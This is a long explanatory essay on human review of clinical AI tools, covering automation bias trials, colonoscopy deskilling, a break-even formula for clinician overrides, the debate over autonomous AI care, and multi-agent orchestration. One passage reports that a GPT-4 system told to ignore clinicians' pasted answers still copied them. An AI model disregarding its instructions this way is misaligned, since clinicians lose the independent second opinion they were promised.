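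The errors that researchers plant may also differ from those a model makes by itself. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a model's own errors. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical sources and cites them, and could change their own. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which is now an old model.

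The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But a gate exists mainly to catch the system's errors, and the physicians did worse on those cases after seeing its answers. The study's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of those (about half) before they saw its answer and in 31 (about a third) afterwards.

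Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases, so replacing the consultation assistant with a junior doctor would not necessarily make the reviewer more independent.

### A hospital trial that found no shift

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from real consultations. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot that questions patients before they see a specialist and then writes the specialist a report with the history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. At two hospitals in western China, the researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The analysis covered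 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

If the specialists had been copying PreA, their notes on its patients should have differed from their other notes. Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell the two apart, and it did little better than chance. They also compared the history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately and found no significant difference between the groups. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt what PreA wrote.

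The study by Tao and colleagues provides good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that doctors notice mistakes. It did not plant errors, and a few wrong diagnoses accepted among 1,380 PreA patients would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes. Copying also can't be detected when the doctor would have written the same thing anyway. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of the cases compared. They clearly disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the part of the note, and in the remaining cases the specialist had left that part blank.

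The specialists also spent an average of 15 seconds on PreA's report and then about three minutes with the patient, so they could ask about anything that seemed wrong or missing. Many reviewers lack this safeguard because they review finished cases asynchronously and have only the record. Most of the specialists (72 of 111) found PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features.

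### Why the laboratory and the clinic may differ

Researchers plant far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. In Dratsch's test cases, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and in the Pakistani trial, half of those in the altered set were. This could distort the results in either direction. For example, we could underestimate how readily clinicians follow a rare error, because a participant who catches two errors in ten minutes may start to check everything, while a clinician who has seen 200 good plans in a row may stop checking.

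The number of patients harmed depends on the error rate too:

share of cases harmed = share of wrong advice × chance that the clinician follows it

In an invented example, 30% of a system's advice is wrong and clinicians follow half of the wrong advice, so 15% of cases go wrong. In a second example, only 2% of the advice is wrong, but clinicians have grown complacent and follow 80% of the wrong advice, so 1.6% of cases go wrong. The second group of clinicians is worse at noticing errors, but their patients are much safer. A frightening result from an experiment therefore may not mean that a clinic should abandon its tool.

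Misdiagnosing a written case also hurts nobody, and clinicians might be more careful when they are responsible for real patients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability, along with the task and the interface, among the factors that seem to change the strength of automation bias. But responsibility can also encourage clinicians to agree with the AI, because agreeing may feel safer. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that a clinician who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice.

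Time pressure is another difference, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested it. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. Across 560 assessments, wrong advice overturned a right judgement 38 times, while right advice corrected a wrong judgement 29 times. Wrong advice overturned right judgements in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but when it did so under pressure, the experts' estimates were further from the truth. A clinician with a queue of cases might therefore make mistakes that are worse but no more frequent.

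That 7% looks much lower than the other results partly because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. By the same measure, the physicians in Chanda's study abandoned a correct answer in only 3% of decisions. But in the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong, they abandoned their answer 17 times, or 35%. A hospital given a reassuring figure by a vendor should ask whether it is a share of all decisions or only of those in which the clinician was initially right and the AI was wrong.

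### What helps clinicians reject only the wrong advice?

A good safeguard against automation bias makes clinicians reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the correct advice. Switching the tool off would stop clinicians from accepting its wrong advice, but they would also lose its correct advice. Many results combine the two effects in a single score, which makes it hard to tell a useful warning from one that only lowers trust in the tool.

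Explanations of the AI's output have been disappointing. In Jabbour's study, visual explanations did not remove the harm done by biased recommendations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced it. The additional gain from the map was too small to rule out chance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research and notes that explanations can even increase over-reliance. They help when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

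Chanda and colleagues found that citations could help or hinder checking. The table separates answers where the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA from answers where the physician thought none did.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
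| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians accepted both good and bad advice more often when they found its citations convincing. The citations may not have caused this, because physicians who already found an answer plausible may have judged its sources more favorably. The numbers on wrong advice are also small. Still, a clinic should not assume that a plan with references is safer to approve quickly.

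Another approach is to ask clinicians for their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. It isn't enough alone, since every physician in Chanda's study answered first and many still abandoned a correct answer. But it does show when the physician and the AI disagree, which is a useful warning.

Chanda's counts give a rough idea of how much extra review acting on that warning would require. In 219 of the 736 decisions, only CORA or only the physician's first answer was right. CORA was right in 171 of these and the physician in 48. A clinic that sent every such case to a second clinician would have to review at least 30% of its cases, and in nearly four out of five of them the AI would have been right. That is too much review for routine messages, but it might be worth it for a new drug or a cancer diagnosis.

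The most promising measure so far is a nudge, a small change to what the clinician sees that leaves the choice open. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), the group behind the Pakistani trial, tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six cases with or without the nudge. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and three of the six contained deliberate errors.

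The nudge had two parts. One showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, so that they would start with realistic expectations. The other rated each recommendation with a number and a red, amber or green light, using the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

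This result is encouraging because the average covers both kinds of case, so it includes any harm from rejecting good advice. But we can't tell from it how much of that harm there was. An average gain of 7.6 points could mean a gain of 15.2 on the flawed cases and no change on the correct ones, or a gain of 25.2 on the flawed cases and a loss of 10 on the correct ones. In a clinic where the AI is nearly always right, the first pattern would improve diagnosis a little and the second would make it worse.

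The coloured light may also work better on planted errors than on ChatGPT's own. Other models have a good chance of detecting an error that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer. But if ChatGPT gets a difficult case wrong by itself, the other models may be wrong for the same reason, and the light would be green. The physician would then have a second automated reason to approve a bad plan. A trial that used ChatGPT's own errors and reported results separately for right and wrong advice would show whether this happens.

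### Do clinicians lose the skill to check?

Automation bias affects the current case, whereas deskilling would gradually weaken a clinician's ability to check the system. A doctor who rarely takes a full history may become worse at telling when one is incomplete. The main evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel and AI software can mark possible ones on the screen.

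In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI. They compared the three months before the centres introduced AI software with the three months after. According to Sánchez, the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

This result has more than one possible explanation, though many people took it as proof that AI erodes skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the total number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that a doctor with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. In their reply to letters in the same journal, Budzyń and colleagues described the study as hypothesis-generating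 and called for better trials.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

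| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, so there was no sign that using the software had made them better or worse at working without it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that range. But the Norwegian study included only six experienced doctors, of whom three improved and three got worse, and it used a different measure of detection.

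The timing also differed. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. If so, the Polish study is more relevant to clinics that use AI most of the time but occasionally expect doctors to work without it. However, *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026, defends an observational study in which doctors also used AI for only some procedures and their unassisted detection did not decline. The reply also urges caution.

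Losing a skill is not always harmful. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. The loss becomes unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs if the AI is missing or misleading. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it.

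Health leaders disagree about how worried to be that AI will make doctors less skilled. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that young colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Technology later made opening the abdomen unnecessary in many cases. The comparison is fair for skills that software replaces, but it is less reassuring for a gate, which depends on the clinician still being able to do what the software did. If a clinic wants its doctors to review histories taken by AI, it should probably have them take some histories themselves.

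### A missed step is harder to see than a wrong answer

Most of these experiments tested how clinicians respond to wrong answers. None tested whether clinicians notice that a tool has ended a history too soon, skipped a check or failed to hand a patient over. Studies of such wrong transitions would be more useful for deciding where to put gates, and the evidence from wrong answers is only a rough substitute.

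The closest evidence concerns findings that the software did not flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without the prompts, and 39% when they worked with them. With the prompts, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and included an unusually high number of errors, but it suggests that clinicians search less when the software gives no warning.

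Failures of this kind can go unnoticed for a long time in real hospitals. Sánchez also describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not tell how often the model missed sepsis. A hospital can find that out only by checking outcomes across many patients.

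In the mammography study, the missed cancer was visible on the image. An incomplete history could be even harder to notice, because everything in the record may be true. If the consultation assistant never asks about the 58-year-old's new tablets, its note can still describe his symptoms accurately and propose a sensible blood test for anaemia. Nothing in the note contradicts the plan, so the doctor can catch the mistake only by thinking of the question the assistant didn't ask.

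But a missing step can be easier to spot than a wrong diagnosis if the screen shows it. Noticing a blank line beside "new medicines" takes no expertise, so a list of missing answers would make reviews safer as well as quicker. The screen should not label the history complete before the doctor has looked at it.

Such a list, like a compulsory question, covers only what the designers thought of in advance. To measure how well its doctors catch other gaps, a clinic could remove one important answer from some practice cases and count how often the doctors ask for it. It should include complete cases too, so that a doctor who sends every case back doesn't get a perfect score.

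## When does human control improve the result, and when does it make it worse?

Human control makes a tool more accurate when clinicians fix more mistakes than they introduce by overruling correct outputs. As the tool improves, they have fewer mistakes to fix and more correct outputs they could wrongly overrule. A reviewer who once improved accuracy can therefore begin to reduce it, even if she works the same way as before.

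### The break-even point

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the chance that the clinician corrects an error, and w the chance of a wrongful override, in which she replaces a correct output with a worse one. With the clinician in control, the remaining errors are the ones she missed plus the ones she added:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

This total is lower than e only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose clinicians correct half of the AI's errors and wrongly override 1% of its correct outputs.

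| AI's error rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Error rate with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.95% | about 3.5% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.98% | about 2% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.99% | about 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 1% | about 1.05% |

The break-even error rate is w ÷ (w + c), which here is just under 2%. The clinician improves the result if the tool's error rate is higher than this and makes it worse if the rate is lower. With a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 times, she increases the number of errors tenfold.

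The condition does not depend on the clinician's own accuracy. A doctor who would get a quarter of cases wrong alone can still improve the results of a tool that gets 5% wrong, if she steps in only when she has a good reason. Even an excellent doctor can make those results worse by rewriting everything to suit her own habits.

Real reviewers may be far from the 1% in the example. The counts from Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study allow a rough estimate. Physicians ended up right in 31 of the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong, so c was about 34%. They ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right, so w was about 10%. With those values, physicians would improve on a system only if it was wrong more than about 24% of the time. CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time, and giving physicians the final say led to 128 wrong answers instead of 92.

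In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician had started with a wrong answer and kept it after seeing CORA's right one. Asking clinicians to answer first may therefore make them reluctant to change their answer.

Both c and w can change. If reviewers grow complacent and catch only 20% of errors, the break-even point in the first example rises to nearly 5%. If the clinic instead reduces wrongful overrides to one in 1,000, the break-even point falls to 0.2%. An approval gate has a c of zero for missed escalations, because nobody receives anything to approve.

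### Weighing errors by harm

The condition so far counts every error equally. If H is the harm done by an uncorrected AI error and h the harm done by a wrongful override, control is worthwhile when

e × c × H > (1 − e) × w × h

Suppose the consultation assistant proposes a drug that clashes with the 58-year-old's blood-pressure tablets. Without a gate, he could end up in hospital. If a doctor wrongly holds back a suitable drug, the patient probably waits a day or two for a phone call. If the bad prescription does 20 times as much harm as the delay, the break-even error rate falls from 2% to about 0.1%, so the gate is worth keeping even for a very good tool.

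The same calculation counts against a gate on emergency calls. Here the AI's error is a false alarm, which wastes a team's time, and the wrongful override is a cancelled alarm for someone having a heart attack. If the cancelled alarm does 20 times as much harm as the false one, the gate reduces total harm only when more than about 29% of alarms are false. If it does 1,000 times as much, which seems more realistic, more than 95% would have to be false.

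The error rate also differs between transitions. Suppose a tool makes 900 routine transitions with an error rate of 0.5% and 100 hard ones with an error rate of 10%. Clinicians again correct half the errors and wrongly override 1% of the correct transitions.

| Transitions that clinicians control | Wrong transitions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.5 |
| All 1,000 | 17.1 |
| Only the 100 hard ones | 10.4 |

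Human control gives the best result when people review only a tenth of the transitions, chosen because they are hard. Reviewing every transition gives a worse result than reviewing none. The benefit depends on knowing which transitions are hard, because a clinic that reviewed 100 at random would end up with slightly more errors than if it had reviewed none.

### The case for leaving the doctor out

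In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* that AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians do, whether or not the physicians use AI. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, limits the claim to five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.

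Some researchers cite studies in which AI already matches or beats physicians at certain clinical tasks. They expect the gap to grow, because AI is improving fast while doctors who rely on it may lose skill. Generalising from medicine and other fields, they argue that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives reasons to think that physicians' control could make AI's results worse. People often distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. About 75% of studies found this "algorithm aversion", and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The article also cites chess, where people working with computers could once beat a computer alone but had lost that advantage by 2017.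 The comparison favors AI, though, because a chess program can see the whole board, while a consultation assistant may not know that a patient has started taking new tablets.

Emanuel also described something close to the break-even condition in an interview reported by Southwick (2026) in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. He imagined an AI that is right 99.9% of the time and said that a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to fix one. His arithmetic is sound. Clinicians who catch half of that system's errors break even only if they wrongly override fewer than one correct output in 2,000. A hospital would need to see about 6,000 correct outputs with no wrongful overrides to be reasonably confident that its clinicians were that careful.

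But the generalisation is too broad, because an AI can be more accurate than a doctor and still have an error rate above the break-even point. For example, a doctor with a 15% error rate can improve the results of an AI with a 5% error rate if she catches half of its errors and rarely interferes otherwise, but whether she does so has to be measured.

Two of the authors, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, have a direct commercial interest in the answer. Neal runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. In *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS, on healthcare, AI, ethics*, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, wonders whether this is "the strongest possible conflict of interest". Vinod can also profit from supervised care. In another essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, he disclosed that he had invested in a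 primary care company that his son helped to found, where AI assistants work under doctors' supervision. The conflict is a good reason to check the evidence closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Some of the opposing arguments were no more rigorous. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Most people probably wouldn't, but that doesn't settle whether a doctor should approve an AI tool's decision to stop taking a patient's history or its choice of blood test.

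### What averages can hide

The broadest support for the generalisation comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on humans working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics, pairing the two improved results where humans alone had outperformed AI, but where AI alone had outperformed humans, adding a human made results significantly worse than those of AI alone.

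We would expect this pattern if w is often high, and it suggests that a human check can do harm. But an average doesn't show where to put gates. In the example with 1,000 transitions, an experiment in which clinicians reviewed everything would find that they made the AI's results worse, even though the best arrangement includes clinician review.

Medical Economics also describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This finding is weaker than the essay's claim that the physician makes results worse, because the teams may have done as well as the AI. If they did, a hospital could still keep the physician for other reasons.

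### One set of cases, two ways of working

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial in this debate, which did not test overrides. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders gave points for the final diagnosis and also for plausible alternatives, evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps.

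Physicians with ChatGPT had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that such results contradict the idea that a human and a computer together do better than either alone, which specialists call the fundamental theorem of informatics.

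The physicians received a chatbot, not a finished answer to accept or reject, and more than half of them used such tools less than once a month or had never used one. The researchers, by contrast, had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone. The trial shows that giving doctors a chatbot wasn't enough to improve their reasoning, but it doesn't estimate how often they would wrongly override a system that provided a finished answer.

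Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same six cases and scoring with 70 physicians, but changed how the physicians worked with the AI. A customised version of GPT-4 analysed each case separately from the clinician, then produced a joint view that showed where the two agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The trial randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders. Clinicians either saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, or answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's analysis.

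| Who answered | Goh and colleagues (medians) | Everett and colleagues (means) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician with usual resources | 74% | 75% |
| Clinician with an ordinary chatbot | 76% | not tested |
| Clinician first, then AI | not tested | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | not tested | 85% |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

With the structured system, clinicians came much closer to the AI's own score, and the remaining gap was small enough that it could be due to chance. The model was not noticeably better than in the earlier trial, so the improvement probably came from the structured workflow, although the later participants also had more experience with generative AI. This casts some doubt on the claim that people will worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them, because how much they do so seems to depend partly on the system's design.

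The overall difference between clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first and those who answered first could also be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. When those who answered first then saw the AI's view, their scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point out of four, while 13 of the rises were by three or four points.

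Going first might be less helpful when the AI is wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) connects order to the Pakistani trial in which planted errors lowered physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, so their result shows which order works better with a mostly accurate AI.

The clinicians also influenced the AI. Those who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The model had instructions to ignore these answers while forming its own view, but it did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. A clinic that wants an independent second opinion should keep the clinician's answer out of the system until the AI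 has finished its own.

Both trials studied answers to cases in which the history, examination and test results were already written up, so no participant had to decide whether the history was complete. Everett and colleagues varied the order of two steps, but they fixed that order in advance. Their trial is evidence that order can matter, but it doesn't show whether software or a clinician should choose it.

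GPT-4 is also an old model. Today's systems, working alone, would probably score higher on complete written cases, which would lower e and strengthen Emanuel's argument for that kind of work.

### Who gets the facts out of the patient?

Robert Wachter, the physician whose book the *JAMA* essay criticises, replied in an essay called "On Straw Men and Doormen". In their September answer, included in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote him as accepting that AI will often outperform humans when it has "a curated set of facts". He adds that "we doctors may sometimes get in the way if we try to intervene".

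Wachter objects that patients don't arrive with a curated set of facts. He cited a 2026 Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, in which AI was much worse at diagnosis when lay people prompted it than when it received the written case. He thinks patients usually don't know which details are important, so a physician has to draw them out.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that Bean and colleagues had tested how people relay someone else's case, not how they describe their own symptoms. A participant might read that the patient had the worst headache of their life but tell the chatbot about a "bad headache". They argue that a person who really had that headache would have told the chatbot it was the worst of their life.

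This is a fair criticism, since a person in pain has information that a person reading a script does not. But it addresses only half of Wachter's point. The 58-year-old knows he started new tablets but may not mention them if he sees no connection with his breathlessness. Being the patient helps him describe the symptom accurately, but it doesn't help him know which other facts a doctor would want.

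Their better reply is that AI can ask patients questions. They cite a study of Google's AMIE in which expert physicians rated how well it and human physicians questioned patients in simulated consultations. For drawing out the main complaint, 97% of AMIE's ratings were favourable, compared with 50% of the physicians'. For medication history, 68% of AMIE's were favourable, compared with 45%. However, the patients were actors, so this study, like Bean's, relied on people describing an illness they did not have. If that is a serious flaw in Bean's study, it weakens this one at least a little.

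The two results may be compatible. In Bean's study, the lay person had to decide what to tell the chatbot, while AMIE led the conversation and chose the next question. A tool that takes the history itself may do much better than one that relies on the patient to volunteer the right facts. If so, the dispute is more about who runs the first phase of the consultation than about whether AI can diagnose, and AMIE's results are some of the better evidence for letting software run that phase. We can't tell from them whether a physician who could add a question at the end would have improved the history or made it worse.

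The written case matters because, as Ranji explains in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, clinicians learn to turn a patient's account into a standard summary, and LLMs diagnose well in simulations when they receive one. The doctor has therefore done part of the work before the AI starts. Wachter expects AI to learn this skill too. He still disagrees with Emanuel and Baker-Butler about what else a physician contributes, which the doorman in his title represents. A hotel that thinks a doorman's job is to open the door can replace him with a machine and only later discover what else he did.

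Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman "doesn't cause deaths", whereas doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. They also cite research suggesting that people driving cars with automatic safety features cause 70% more deaths than Waymo's driverless cars would. These figures are serious, but they measure doctors' and drivers' own errors, not how many of an AI's errors a doctor would catch or how many errors she would add.

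### Evidence from real patients

Studies of real cases come closer to clinical practice, though not always as close as their headlines suggest. A 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues, separate from the AMIE trial in Boston, was widely reported as showing that AI beat emergency doctors. Seampoint's *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine* describes it as a retrospective analysis of second opinions on 76 cases at one academic centre. Giving a good second opinion on a past case is useful and could justify showing AI advice to an emergency doctor, but it is a different job from deciding, with the patient present, whether to keep asking questions or call the resuscitation team.

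Emanuel and Baker-Butler put more weight on a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 visits. The AI questioned each patient in a structured online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made their own. By Emanuel and Baker-Butler's account, the physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's, even though the patients were real and nobody had organized the facts beforehand.

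This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence on their side, but it is narrower than it sounds. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the setting was virtual urgent care and the complaints were among the simplest, mainly respiratory and urinary. The physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded, so they could have favoured one side. Doctors who have access to the AI's advice also don't always read it, and a doctor who hasn't read a recommendation hasn't meaningfully overridden it. In the Boston AMIE trial, some doctors never had a chance to look at the transcript.

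The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, so researchers can compare its advice with a physician's only in the other 79%. The result therefore supports selective control, in which the tool handles simple cases when its confidence is high and a physician handles the rest. It gives little support for removing the physician from every case.

None of this shows whether patients got better. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji argues that medicine has made this mistake before, when hospitals spent decades improving what was easy to measure, such as whether staff followed a recommended step, and sometimes found that patients were no better off. He cites a randomised trial of an LLM-based support system in Kenyan primary care clinics. The system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment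 plans but did not affect treatment failure, the trial's main outcome.

The Kenyan trial is a good reason not to assume that a better note means better care. It isn't direct evidence against autonomous AI, because the system supported clinicians rather than replacing them. Emanuel could even argue that the clinicians made its advice less effective, which we can't check because the trial had no group treated by AI alone. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who has written widely on AI, commented that the essay's claim "remains unproven", and Emanuel agrees that too few of the studies took place in real clinics. He says regulation, liability and payment rules make such studies hard to run.

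### Letting the software choose the steps

A few of the essay's examples do concern the sequence. In one, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator worked through 56 difficult cases within a budget of $8,000, so it had to choose which tests were worth paying for. According to Medical Economics, it reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, at a 19.1% lower cost per case. But the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The comparison also didn't include physicians working with the orchestrator, so it can't show what would happen if a physician could stop it or add a test.

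A 2023 randomised trial gives better evidence for a much narrower task. A voice-based AI adjusted the insulin dose of patients with type 2 diabetes. They reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it in the usual way. The software made the same kind of decision repeatedly and could measure the effect each time. Much of the benefit may have come from not having to wait for a doctor. This is a real advantage of automated transitions, but the break-even condition includes it only if the clinic counts delay as a harm.

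An AI model that gets the final diagnosis right may still do poorly at the steps before it. Seampoint also describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, who tested 21 AI models at each stage of diagnosis. They found the models' reasoning "brittle precisely where uncertainty and nuance matter most". If the models are weakest in the early stages, a clinic would gain more from checking whether the history supports the list of diagnoses than from checking the last line of the plan.

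### When is it worth having several agents?

In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) examine when it is worth choosing between agents, each of which can be an AI, a human, or a human using an AI. They divide the work into kinds of case, which they call regions, and estimate how often each agent is right in each region. An orchestrator then sends each case to the agent expected to do best.

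Suppose 80% of a clinic's cases are routine and 20% are unusual.

| Who handles the case | Routine cases right | Unusual cases right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Clinician | 85% | 80% | 84% |
| Either, chosen at random | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| The better one for each kind of case | 95% | 80% | 92% |

Bhatt and colleagues measure the value of orchestration by dividing the best achievable accuracy by the accuracy of random choice. Here that is 92 ÷ 86, or about 1.07. If the agents were equally good at everything, the ratio would be 1. They prove that orchestration can be worthwhile only if the agents differ in performance or cost.

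The ratio can mislead a clinic, however, because nobody would choose at random between an AI and a doctor. Suppose the AI improved to 85% on unusual cases. It would then be better than the clinician at everything, and using it alone would give 93% accuracy. The ratio would still be about 1.05, even though the clinic would have no reason to send anyone to the clinician. A clinic should instead compare orchestration with its best single agent. By that measure, orchestration gains four points over AI alone in the table, but would gain nothing after the AI's improvement.

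The *JAMA* essay predicts that AI will be the better agent in every region of the five tasks, but it acknowledges a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including in diagnosing one intermittent heart rhythm disorder and in cases with unusual features. If regions where physicians do better persist, and software can recognise them in time, sending those cases to a human improves the result even when AI is better on average.

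Recognising the unusual cases is the difficult part. If the orchestrator in the table spots only half of them and mistakenly sends 5% of the routine cases to the clinician, the gain over AI alone shrinks from 4 points to 1.6. The unusual cases it misses go to the AI, which handles them worse than the clinician does.

Costs can also undo the benefit. Bhatt and colleagues divide an agent's expected performance by its cost. Suppose a clinician costs 50 times as much per case as the AI, and on unusual cases she is right 80% of the time and the AI 60%. The AI would still score far higher. Their framework can prevent this by ruling out certain agents for certain cases before comparing the rest. A hospital could, for example, reserve all suspected emergencies for humans, whatever the price.

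They also tested who should choose, which hardly any of the clinical studies did. In an online experiment, 80 people answered multiple-choice mathematics questions from elementary to college level. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to an AI or a simulated human helper, whose answer they had to accept. In an earlier pilot, people with no help got about 60% right.

| Who decided when to use a helper | Questions right |
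|---|---|
| The participant, freely | 58% |
| The participant, with suggestions from the software | about 61% |
| The software, after the participant had made a mistake | 65.2% |

Under the last arrangement, the software still made suggestions, but participants who got a question wrong on their own had to hand over the next one at that level. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that people are poor orchestrators when they have several helpers and no guidance. The difference between 58% and 60% is too small to support a firm conclusion, and part of the later gain may have come from people paying more attention after a mistake.

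Participants earned 10 points for a right answer, but lost 3 for using the AI and 7 for using the human helper. Based on the published accuracy figures, an average participant would have scored highest by never asking for help. Forcing people to get help could therefore have raised their accuracy while lowering their score.

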